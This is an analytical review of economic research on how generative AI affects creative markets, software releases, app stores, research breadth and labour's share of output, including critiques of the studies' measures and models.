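The estimates exclude anything that affected the whole site equally. Goldberg (2026) gave revised estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, a talk about the same marketplace. The 2025 figures below are the paper's logarithmic estimates converted to percentages.

| Monthly measure | All, 2025 paper | Human-made only, 2025 paper | All, 2026 talk | Human-made only, 2026 talk |
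|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | −22% | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% | +82% | −28% |

Both versions show that the market grew and that AI displaced a substantial amount of human work. The count of human artists covers only people who uploaded at least one human-made image that month, so some of the missing artists may have switched to AI.

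Human output had already fallen by 14%, most of the eventual 20% decline, in the six months between the announcement and the arrival of competing AI images. Sales of human images fell by 13% in those months and by 32% afterwards, so the AI images themselves probably reduced sales more than they reduced output.

The growth in total sales is less certain than the fall in sales of human-made images. The data show only whether an image had ever sold, and Goldberg and Lam's main estimate counts any sale in the month the image was published. When they spread sales over later months, in line with the delays they observed, the rise in total sales shrank to 13%, while the fall for human-made images was 34%. An image that sold once counts the same as one that sold a hundred times, so the study can't show whether a few hit images were taking a larger share of sales.

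The comparison group is also imperfect. Before AI, 82% of new images under brand names sold, compared with 24% of those under ordinary terms. The two groups had followed similar trends, but a market where most new images sell may respond differently to a shock.

For the long tail, the most interesting result is the split by size. The median ordinary or brand term had 374 images before AI:

| | Terms with fewer images | Terms with more images |
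|---|---|---|
| All new images | +163% | +85% |
| New human-made images | −13% | −25% |
| All sales | +63% | +35% |
| Sales of human-made images | −23% | −38% |

When more images became available, sales grew fastest in small subjects, which suggests that the cost of making pictures, and not only weak demand, had held some niches back. Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are especially likely to lose human work, but their estimates are mixed. The chance of selling a new human-made image fell more in small markets than in larger ones (by 7 percentage points against 4), while human output and total human sales fell less.

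The economists measured quality with a model trained on pre-AI images to predict from an image's appearance and tags whether it would sell. The average score of new images rose by about 1% in the 2025 paper and by 10% in the 2026 estimates. Human-made images also improved slightly, so the artists who left were probably making weaker ones. A high score means an image resembles what buyers wanted before AI, and the model was only moderately good at predicting which images would sell.

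### How different the new images were

To measure variety, Goldberg and Lam used a Google model to convert each image into an embedding of more than a thousand numbers. They averaged the embeddings of all pre-AI images under each search term to get a centre, then compared every new image with it using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Average similarity to the old centre fell by 0.023 from about 0.66, so the new images were less like the old ones. The economists defined variety as the standard deviation of the new images' distances from that centre. It rose by 0.005 from an average of 0.081, or about 6%, which doesn't match the rise of 28% to 35% given in the paper's introduction. Variety fell slightly among human-made images alone.

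The standard deviation of distances is a poor measure of how much images differ from each other. If every old picture of a tennis ball lies at a distance of 1 from the centre, each in a different direction, the standard deviation is zero, however varied the pictures are. If an equal number of nearly identical AI pictures is then added, all at a distance of 3, the standard deviation rises to 1, although the AI pictures add only one new look.

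Plots in the 2025 paper show that AI images filled areas earlier pictures had left empty, but crowded those areas with many similar images. Using newer measures, Goldberg found that AI production was heavily concentrated on certain kinds of image, which could limit its value to buyers. Human artists responded by moving into niches. The 2025 finding that AI adds variety therefore looks weaker than the finding that it adds images and sales.

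### Illustrators and photographers

A marketplace's totals can hide what happens to individual artists. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, followed about 735,000 artists on Pixiv, the largest site for anime- and manga-style art. The NovelAI image generator, released in October 2022, was unusually good at this style but couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes consistent from panel to panel, so it was much more useful for single illustrations than for comics. By November, 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. The economists used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

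Fewer than 0.5% of established creators switched mainly to AI. New arrivals made most of the AI images, and illustrators among them uploaded about 15 works a month, against 1.6 for established illustrators. After the launch:

- Established illustrators uploaded 10% fewer works than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14% among those who mostly linked to sites where they sold their work.
- The most prolific 1% cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less prolific half increased theirs by about 7%.
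- Each human-made illustration received roughly 30% fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save works they like.

Illustrations lost more bookmarks in franchises where AI was more common. Most works on Pixiv are fan art, so Kim and colleagues compared franchises such as Pokémon by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A franchise with a ratio 0.5 higher lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per work. The difference in uploads was only about 7% and could be due to chance. The evidence that AI competed for viewers is therefore stronger than the evidence that this competition made artists stop drawing. Some of the estimated loss could also be a gain for comics, if viewers tired of AI illustrations and spent more time on comics.

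Illustrators in the most exposed franchises began drawing characters from more franchises. Those who had relied most on descriptive tags popular with AI users cut the share of such tags from about 20% to 18%, while other illustrators used them slightly more. This could be an effort to avoid competing with AI. But the economists grouped illustrators by the tags they had used before the launch, and people with unusual habits in one period tend to look more ordinary in the next, even if nothing has changed.

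Photographers reacted to AI before it could compete with them. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied Unsplash, a site where most photos are free to use. In summer 2020, Unsplash released data on 25,000 nature photos for training commercial AI. Contributors with photos in the release left the site more often than others, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer photos per month. Professionals and successful photographers cut back most.

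The photos that the affected group still uploaded were about 5% less varied and 30% less novel, judged by how closely their keywords matched those of existing photos. Most of this decline came from a change in who was uploading, not from individuals changing their style. The photographers' activity on Instagram didn't fall, so they may have kept taking pictures that they no longer uploaded to Unsplash. The economists estimate that opening the whole catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the flow of new photos and tripled the number of near-copies within a year.

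The 10% fall on Pixiv is smaller partly because that study covers nearly everyone, including people who post once a month. Peukert and colleagues looked at photographers whose work the photo site's editors had selected. Those photographers had also learned that a company would use their work for training, while the Pixiv artists faced a flood of competing images.

Theory offers little help in predicting which artists will lose most. Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, predicts both more traffic for top creators and more openings for niche ones. In the model, a work of quality *q* receives traffic of

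*T* = θ*q*^β

where θ sets the overall level of traffic. If β is 1, a work that is 10% better gets 10% more traffic, and if β is 3, it gets 33% more. A high β therefore produces the superstar effect. But the model puts all works on a single scale of quality, so it leaves out differences in taste. Zhang's case for niches rests on a verbal argument that cheaper production will serve more tastes.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts a different split, in which AI takes the cheap end of the market, human creators keep an expensive niche and the middle disappears. The evidence from images doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Artists making weaker images seem to have left the stock marketplace, but on Pixiv the least active illustrators posted more and the most active cut back most. The prediction is about differences in skill, and neither study sorts artists that way.

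### Better ideas that resemble one another

Experiments can test more directly whether AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that AI help made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues found the same trade-off in ideas for new products.

In a 2021 class, 50 MBA students proposed products priced at $50 or less for college students. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce another 200, half of them after it was shown six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product and, in a separate survey, how novel it was.

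| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase score | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty score | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity between ideas | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 most appealing ideas, and students supplied the other five. Rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed their scores, so better writing doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. GPT-4's ideas were also more similar to each other than the students' were. At least 80% of that gap remained after an AI had rewritten all the ideas, so the products themselves were more alike.

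These results complicate the worry that a narrower spread of quality in AI-generated songs would mean far fewer hits. GPT-4's ideas covered a narrower range of subjects than the students' ideas, but varied about as much in quality. A source can therefore produce many strong ideas while missing whole subjects. Student ideas that were further from anything GPT-4 suggested had lower purchase scores, so the subjects it missed were also less popular on average. A company looking for one bestseller loses little by missing them, but a shop that wants to serve unusual needs loses more.

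Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed three earlier studies alongside their own. The tasks included suggesting sustainable businesses and finding new uses for everyday objects. AI ideas were more alike than people's in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied widely. In the everyday-objects task, average similarity was 0.19 for GPT-3 and 0.17 for people. For business solutions, it was 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for people. The gap tended to be largest in complex, open-ended tasks.

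AI systems can also lose variety when they build on their own output. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which one system drew a picture, another captioned it, and the caption became the prompt for the next picture. A scene of a prime minister struggling to sell a fragile peace deal turned into an empty formal room with red curtains. Nobody chose or corrected the images along the way, though an artist normally would.

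### Getting the variety back

Terwiesch and colleagues tried many ways to make AI ideas more varied. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, using 100 AI ideas for each method:

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Mix of four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary prompt | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, given problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
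| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then diversify them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, given random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each of 100 separate sessions | 0.452 |

The mix of models scored close enough to the students that the difference could be due to chance. It scored well above the average of its four members (about 0.74) but only slightly above the best of them. Much of the benefit of mixing therefore comes from not having to know in advance which model to use. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and later ones generally, but not always, gave more varied suggestions. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored only 0.495 because it kept suggesting desk organizers.

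Giving the model a relevant starting point worked better than asking it to be original. One persona, for example, was a nursing student who works night shifts and so has different needs from other students. When asked for bolder ideas, the model gave many products the same feature, scent. More eccentric personas, including Martians, produced ideas that were further from the students' but still clustered together.

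When 100 separate sessions each received the same request for one idea, the ideas were more alike than under any other method. This result is the most relevant to a market, where people use the model separately. A model can avoid repeating its own suggestions within one session, but not across different people's sessions, and none of those people can see the duplication.

Generating more AI ideas produced slightly closer matches to the students' ideas. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from each student idea to the closest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. The student ideas also came from a single MBA class, and a more mixed group might have had ideas that were even harder to match.

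### AI and the breadth of research topics

Scientists face a similar choice between helping their own work and broadening the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75%.

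Hao and colleagues found that researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. The team converted papers into embeddings and measured the "diameter" of the space covered by samples of AI and non-AI papers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

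The most likely reason is the availability of data, since AI use was more common in areas with plenty of it, while a topic's original impact and funding priority made almost no difference. A biologist who studies a rare deep-sea worm, for example, won't have enough labelled images to train a model. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning that sorts or predicts, not chatbots. The researchers found similar patterns in the generative AI period but call that analysis preliminary.

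According to the paper's summary, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics", but the study compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Adding a cluster of similar papers to the literature doesn't remove any existing topics. Science would narrow only if AI drew researchers away from other topics, or if they would have chosen more varied topics without it. That is plausible, given the rewards in publications and citations, but testing it would require a study that follows the same scientists before and after they adopt AI.

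### When the parts are narrow and the whole is wide

AI-generated ideas can reduce variety when they replace people's own ideas and increase it when they are added to them. Suppose five students each have a different product idea. They all consult the same model, and each gets a better idea than their own, but three of the five new ideas are desk organizers. If the students submit only the new ideas, the class goes from five different products to three. If they submit both sets, it has up to eight.

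The average difference between pictures can fall even when the number of different pictures rises. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures that are all completely different, and someone adds 100 copies of one new picture. The number of different pictures rises from 100 to 101, but the average difference between two pictures falls by about a quarter. An experimenter who measures average similarity would correctly report less variety, yet a buyer who needed the new picture would be better off, even with more duplicates to search through.

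Users also add variety to a marketplace because they want different images. One may want a night-shift nurse in a corridor and another a tennis ball in the rain. Personas had this effect in the product experiment, where they raised GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.757 without any change to the model. Human artists can add more variety by moving away from crowded subjects, as Goldberg reports they did.

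The 2025 stock-image estimates give a rough idea of how much duplication a marketplace can have before variety falls. For every 100 new images that artists would otherwise have uploaded, the marketplace received about 80 human images and 139 AI images. Even if all 20 lost images were unique, the number of different images would still rise if more than one in seven of the AI images differed from everything else on offer. If human output had fallen by 80 images instead, more than half of the AI images would have had to be different. The marketplace also rejects images too similar to each other or to its existing stock, so either share is easier to reach there than on a site that accepts everything.

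## New software and who uses it

A stock image needs little more work once someone has made it, but after writing software, someone still has to check the code, fit it into a project and package a version for users, who then have to find it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much AI tools raised output at each stage and found that most of the initial gain was gone by the later stages.

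### From lines of code to releases

The three economists followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the leading site for storing and sharing code. They combined GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on the use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They studied three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents take on a whole task and return the changes for review.

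The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable, because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. These are the estimated effects on weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
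|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests (changes put forward for review) | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases (packaged versions) | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, the economists looked at two tools that don't use AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro had no lasting rise in commits. Among those who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, commits rose 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

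The headline figure of about 180% more commits overstates the growth in total coding because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The effects were largest among people who coded least. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active.

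An earlier study, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, estimated a much smaller productivity gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. The study ends before coding agents became common. Its finding about experience also doesn't directly contradict the GitHub result, since an experienced programmer may rarely post public code.

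The drop from 180% to 30% is slightly exaggerated, because autonomous agents can't publish releases and add only to the first figure. Without agents, commits rose 145% and releases rose 30%. A release can also be a new version of an old program, so 30% more releases doesn't mean 30% more programs.

To explain the drop, the economists use a model in which each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort. If AI multiplies one stage's output by *G* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

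(0.75 × *G*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once gives 54% more files, and applying it four more times gives 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, because people would still have to review and assemble it.

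Interactive agents have already passed that limit, presumably because they help with later stages too. Demirer says in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) that some remaining bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that AI isn't yet good at. Better agents could therefore raise releases further. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025, near the end of the study.

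### Solo founders on Product Hunt

GitHub's records don't show who is launching new products. Product Hunt, a website where people announce new digital products and visitors vote on them, is more useful for that. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) analysed 160,143 launches there. Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out.

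Solo founders accounted for most of the growth in launches. Between 2022 and 2025, solo launches grew 86% more than team launches. The solo share rose most in categories where teams had been common, such as financial technology, which suggests that AI did some of a co-founder's work. But ChatGPT also created demand for new kinds of products, so cheaper programming may not explain all of the increase.

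Teams still increased their share of the ten highest-ranked products each day, from 50% to 53%, and most of the gain went to teams of four or more. But the number of top places hardly changes, so the number of winners can't double when launches do. Solo founders launched more products once ChatGPT was released but held slightly fewer of these places, down from 3,171 in the 32 months before to 3,036 in the 32 months after.

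Product Hunt's daily ranking is also a poor test of niche products, because many of the site's visitors are technology enthusiasts, investors and other founders. An excellent program that plans routes for piano tuners could still finish near the bottom.

The share of solo products with no further update on Product Hunt within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. The researchers interpret this as a sign of more experimentation through quick, low-commitment launches, although the figure also includes products that founders kept improving without announcing the changes there.

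Solo products also became about 4% more distinctive relative to team products, measured by how few products launched on the same day shared the same combination of tags. This is only weak evidence of variety, because two nearly identical to-do list apps can have different tags.

### New apps with few users

The growth in new products is easiest to see in app stores. Demirer and colleagues collected data on new apps and on how many people used them in their first three months:

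| | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 | Definition of a tiny audience | Share of new apps with a tiny audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Under 10 ratings | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | 60,000 | Up to 100 downloads | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | 13,000 | Under 10 downloads | Rose from 18% to 31% |

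A fourth marketplace, SourceForge, which offers desktop software, had no similar surge.

The economists then added up the early use of all the apps released each month, measured by ratings for Apple and by downloads for Google and Chrome. The totals for Apple and Google were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, while Chrome's continued an earlier decline. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the flat totals rule out a long-tail benefit, in which many small audiences add up to a large one. They also argue that if people were switching to apps that suited them better, fewer new apps would have such tiny audiences.

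The second argument is too strong, because the number of successes can rise even as the success rate falls. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps would still rise if the number of new apps grew by more than half. *The Vibe Coding Effect* (Tilley, 2026) reports 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, using figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. If 21% of the earlier apps and 14% of the later ones reached ten ratings, the number that did so rose by about 23%.

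An app can also be useful to many people and still get fewer than ten ratings. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) describes Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer who had long wanted to read all his news in one place. He had never made a mobile app, but built one by "vibecoding", or telling an AI in ordinary language what the software should do. The app had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. If one downloader in 200 left a rating, it would have six or seven ratings, and the study would count it among the apps with a tiny audience.

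The economists can't tell whether most of the new apps are bad or people just haven't found them. Their usage data also end in early 2026, before much of the surge.

### A longer tail of apps, but probably not a thicker one

Later figures show app releases growing even faster while demand barely changes. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that new App Store releases doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads rose by just 2%. TechSpot (2026) puts the number of new apps at almost 560,000. At that pace, the year's total would pass one million, above the 2016 record of 890,000. Part of the surge is a recovery, because yearly releases had fallen to about 420,000 by 2022.

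To find out whether less popular apps are also gaining share, a researcher could check whether each year's 1,000 most-used apps account for a falling share of downloads, hours and spending.

The evidence so far suggests that the tail is getting longer but not much thicker. Total early use of new apps was flat in 2025 while Apple's store took in about 30% more of them, implying that the average new app there received roughly 23% fewer ratings. Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026) also found that downloads and time spent held fairly steady in most of the largest markets. These figures don't settle the question, because the most popular apps could be losing users to older obscure apps, or to a few of the new ones. Some of the new apps also add little variety. TechSpot describes many as AI-generated clones of established apps.

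Consumers spent an estimated $155.8 billion on mobile apps in 2025, up 21.6%, while downloads fell by 2.7%, according to Appfigures data reported in 9to5Mac's *Subscriptions carried the app economy as downloads declined in 2025*. At least some of the new money went to the highest-earning apps. Three more apps, including ChatGPT, passed $1 billion in in-app revenue that year, according to GameDev Reports' *Sensor Tower*.

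Other revenue figures are ambiguous evidence of concentration. 9to5Mac reports data from RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for app makers. Recurring revenue grew by 306% for the top 10% of apps and by 80% for the top 25%, and fell by 33% for the bottom quarter. The first two numbers are most likely cut-off points in a ranking of apps by growth. If so, they show that some apps grew much faster than others, but not that revenue shifted to the largest apps.

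RevenueCat also found that 17% of new apps in 2025 reached $1,000 a month in recurring revenue, down from 19% in 2024. As with ratings, a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer successes. If the number of new subscription apps grew by 30%, as it did for all new apps on Apple's store, the number reaching $1,000 a month rose by about 16%.

Apple's results show no sign that the extra apps have brought in much extra business. Its finance chief described App Store performance in the three months to September 2026 as "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). But weaker mobile gaming and changes to the store's business model in some countries could have offset gains elsewhere.

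### Software with a market of one

None of these counts includes software that people build for themselves or for one workplace and never publish. Such software leaves no sales record, but it may be the clearest case of a niche product, since it may have only one user.

The extra work of publishing an app gives people a reason not to publish. Pérez spent five weeks on a prototype and two more preparing it for the App Store. Someone who only wanted to use the app to read the news could have skipped those last two weeks.

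Suppose a choir director wants a program that schedules rehearsals around the singers' shift work. The program would be worth $300 more to the director than anything on sale, but a programmer would charge $3,000, so nobody builds it. With AI, the director can build it with a $20 subscription and an afternoon of their time, which they value at $100, leaving them $180 ahead. Twenty other choirs might pay $10 each for the program, but $200 probably wouldn't cover the work of adapting it for them.

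The only recorded sale is the AI subscription, paid to a large company. If the director also cancels a $60-a-year scheduling app, sales of niche software fall even though the director now has a better tool.

Data on private software are scarce. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 to check how much their public data missed. Public activity identified only 24.2% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, so most of the others were probably using it on private projects. The figure doesn't separate commercial products from personal tools, and private projects can be either. The study also left out Replit and Lovable, which let people without programming skills build apps. Those people have the most to gain from private software because they previously couldn't write it.

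Some published apps may have started as personal tools. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports that among the five categories with the most new releases in early 2026, utilities moved up and productivity apps joined the list. People might write such apps to solve their own problems, though professional developers also make many of them.

Researchers could survey people about what they had built with AI, whether they still used it months later and what they would have used otherwise. The new software adds to variety if most of them would have managed without any, but if most would have bought an app or hired a programmer, part of the gain comes from work that app makers and programmers have lost.

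## A model of automation and niche work

When AI can do part of a specialist's job, the specialist may lose work or get more done. Kausik (2023), in *Long Tails and the Impact of GPT on Labor*, argues that the outcome depends on how much of the long tail of the specialist's tasks the AI can do. An accountant's clients mostly want common services, such as a tax return, but many occasionally need a rare one, such as advice on an inheritance from abroad. If software handles only the common requests, the accountant has more time for the rare ones, but if it handles those too, the accountant has little left to sell.

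The argument is about white-collar services. Drivers want many different cars, but assembling cars can still be repetitive work.

### From helping workers to replacing them

In a numerical example, Kausik applies Goel and colleagues' satisfaction curves for products to requests for a worker's services. A client counts as satisfied if the worker and the software can together handle at least 90% of that client's requests.

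| | No software | Software for common requests | Software for some rare requests too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled by worker and software together | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Clients satisfied, out of 100 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Clients the software could satisfy alone | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Clients credited to the worker | 50 | 78 | 80 |
| Change in the worker's output | | +56% | +2.6% |

In the middle column, software handles the most common 30% of requests. Alone, it would satisfy only 2 clients in 100, but the worker spends the saved time on rarer requests, and output rises from 50 clients to 78. Better software then adds only 2 more. After that, each additional client the software can satisfy alone leaves the worker with one fewer.

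The worker's output returns to its original level when the software can satisfy 50 clients on its own. On the same curve, the software then handles about 80% of requests.

The 56% gain depends on generously crediting the worker with every client the software couldn't satisfy alone, even though the software handles a third of the requests. By the same logic, the software would be credited with 30 clients, because without it the number satisfied would drop from 80 to 50. The two credits add up to 108, more than the 80 satisfied clients, so the example can't show how much of the gain would go to wages and how much to the software company.

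Higher output per worker can also mean fewer workers. If each accountant can satisfy 56% more clients and the number of clients stays the same, the profession needs 36% fewer accountants. Kausik suggests that automation can lower prices and so create demand for more varied services, but the growth in demand will vary by occupation.

### Switchboard operators and accountants

Two historical examples illustrate the argument. Telephone operators once connected every call by hand. Automatic exchanges first took over local calls, the most common kind. Area codes then let callers dial long-distance numbers themselves, and country codes later let them dial international ones. Once automation covered the whole distribution of calls, the operators' jobs disappeared.

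Despite spreadsheets, tax programs and bookkeeping software, the number of accountants in the United States grew by about 35% between 2000 and 2022, while the population grew by 18%. Accountants' real wages also rose. *The Winner-Take-All Society* had described tax software replacing thousands of accountants, and a 2013 forecast gave accounting jobs a 98% chance of automation. The number of accountants still grew more slowly than the economy, which expanded by about 55%, so there were roughly 13% fewer accountants per dollar of real output.

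These cases fit the argument, but Kausik chose them knowing how they had turned out. The argument predicts gains for the operators during the period when only local calls were automatic. Figures for their pay and output in that period would make their history a better test, but he gives none.

### A race between automation and new tasks

In *Long Tails, Automation and Labor* (2023), Kausik applies the idea to a whole economy. The model has four steps:

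1. Rank all tasks by how much output they produce. The top fraction *r* of tasks produces a share *P*(*r*) = *r*^*n* of all output. If *n* is 1, every task produces the same amount, and the smaller *n* is, the more the top tasks dominate.
2. Machines do the top fraction *a* of tasks and people do the rest. Machines therefore produce *a*^*n* of output, and labour's share is 1 − *a*^*n*.
3. Producers automate mature tasks, which raises *a* at a rate σ.
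4. Consumers want new things, so new niche tasks join the list while old tasks become obsolete. This lowers *a* at a rate *a*δ.

The last step depends on *a* because new tasks reduce the fraction that machines do by more when that fraction is larger. If machines do 50 of 100 tasks and ten new niche tasks appear, *a* falls from 50% to 50/110, or about 45%. If machines did only 10 of the 100, it would fall by less than one percentage point.

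Putting the two rates together gives

d*a*/d*t* = σ − *a*δ

Automation stops gaining ground when σ equals *a*δ, which happens at *a* = σ/δ. Starting from *a*₀, the automated fraction after time *t* is

*a* = σ/δ + (*a*₀ − σ/δ) × *e*^(−δ*t*)

The second term shrinks toward zero, so labour's share tends to 1 − (σ/δ)^*n*. People keep some of the work forever if σ is smaller than δ. Kausik describes this as a contest between consumers and suppliers, not between people and machines.

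### Two fits and two limits

Kausik fitted the model to two measures of labour's share in the United States:

| | Wages and salaries, 1948–2021 | Estimate from median earnings, 1979–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| σ/δ | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| *n* | 0.868 (corrected) | 0.857 |
| Error | 2.4% | 1.5% in the first half, 3.4% in the second |
| Eventual labour share | About 37% | About 19% |

The paper prints the first *n* as 8.68 × 10⁻², or 0.0868, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.868. With the printed value, labour's share would be about 7% in 1948 and eventually fall below 5%. With 0.868, it starts at 52%, falls to 43% by 2021 and tends to 37%, as the paper reports. The decline is slow because the gap between *a* and its limit takes about 55 years to halve.

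Kausik fitted the model to median earnings up to early 2001 and used it to predict the later data, which is a fairer test than fitting all the data at once. But he doesn't report how well a straight line would have done, and a straight line can also fit a slow, smooth decline.

The limits of 37% and 19% differ partly because the two series measure different things. The second is the median worker's earnings times the share of people in work, divided by output per person. It falls when high earners' pay grows faster than the median, even if workers as a group receive the same share of income.

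A month later, Kausik fitted almost the same wage series equally well with a different explanation, so the fit is weak evidence of the cause. *Cognitive Aging and Labor Share* (2023) drops the assumption that σ/δ is constant and proposes that δ falls as the population ages, because older consumers ask for fewer new variants of things. This version has the same error of about 2.4%, using three parameters instead of four. In it, labour's share has no permanent floor at 37% and keeps falling as long as the median age rises. Other proposed causes of the decline include globalization, weaker unions and the growing market power of large companies.

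The fitted *n* also gives little support to the long-tail part of the theory. With *n* at 0.868, the top 20% of tasks produce only 25% of output, so the distribution of output across tasks has almost no head. In the American car market, which Kausik uses to illustrate a long tail, the top 20% of brands have about 60% of sales, which would require an *n* of about 0.32. When tasks are nearly equal in size, labour's share depends little on whether machines take the common ones first.

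### Will new tasks keep up?

The model's forecast depends on σ/δ staying constant. As evidence, Kausik divides the number of people employed in science and technology by the number with a college education, and finds the ratio largely flat from 1960 to 2017. These two counts are loose stand-ins for the speed of automation and the demand for new things, and the data stop five years before ChatGPT's release.

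Labour's eventual share is sensitive to the ratio. If AI raised σ by 20% and left δ unchanged, the share would fall from 37% to 27%. A 50% increase in σ would reduce it to 11%, and a 72% increase would reduce it to zero. If AI raised both by the same percentage, the share wouldn't change. People now build private software for themselves, which is one sign that AI may create new niche tasks, though AI may also do many of those tasks.

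The fitted δ of 0.0127 a year implies that 63% of tasks in 2018 were new since 1940. Autor and Thompson report a similar figure in *Beyond Job Displacement*, where about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. The match may be luck, since one figure is a share of tasks and the other a share of employment, and the median-earnings fit implies that more than 80% of tasks were new.

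In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a similar race, but in their model the direction of research responds to costs. If automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, companies have less reason to automate and more reason to create tasks for people. Kausik's equation lacks this correction, so a rise in σ/δ would permanently lower labour's share.

Wages can rise even when labour's share of output falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) start from the fact that the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If the share fell from 43% to 37%, wages would still rise as long as output per hour grew by more than about 16%. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output. The estimate assumes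 competitive markets. If companies took a larger share through market power, wages would fall. Workers in particular occupations can also lose out even when the average wage rises.

### The long tail test

To find out whether AI was ready to replace specialists in 2023, Kausik asked chatbots about people in decreasing order of fame. ChatGPT's biography of Barack Obama had no errors. Its biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put him on the wrong company boards. Its biography of Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, had six mistakes, including a job he had never held and three awards he doesn't seem to have won.

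ChatGPT also got three of six digits of pi wrong, although it had just written out pi correctly. Microsoft's Bing, which could search the web, passed both tests but got all four digits wrong when the number was pi divided by three. Kausik concluded that "absent breakthroughs", such systems would make people more productive and would not cause mass displacement.

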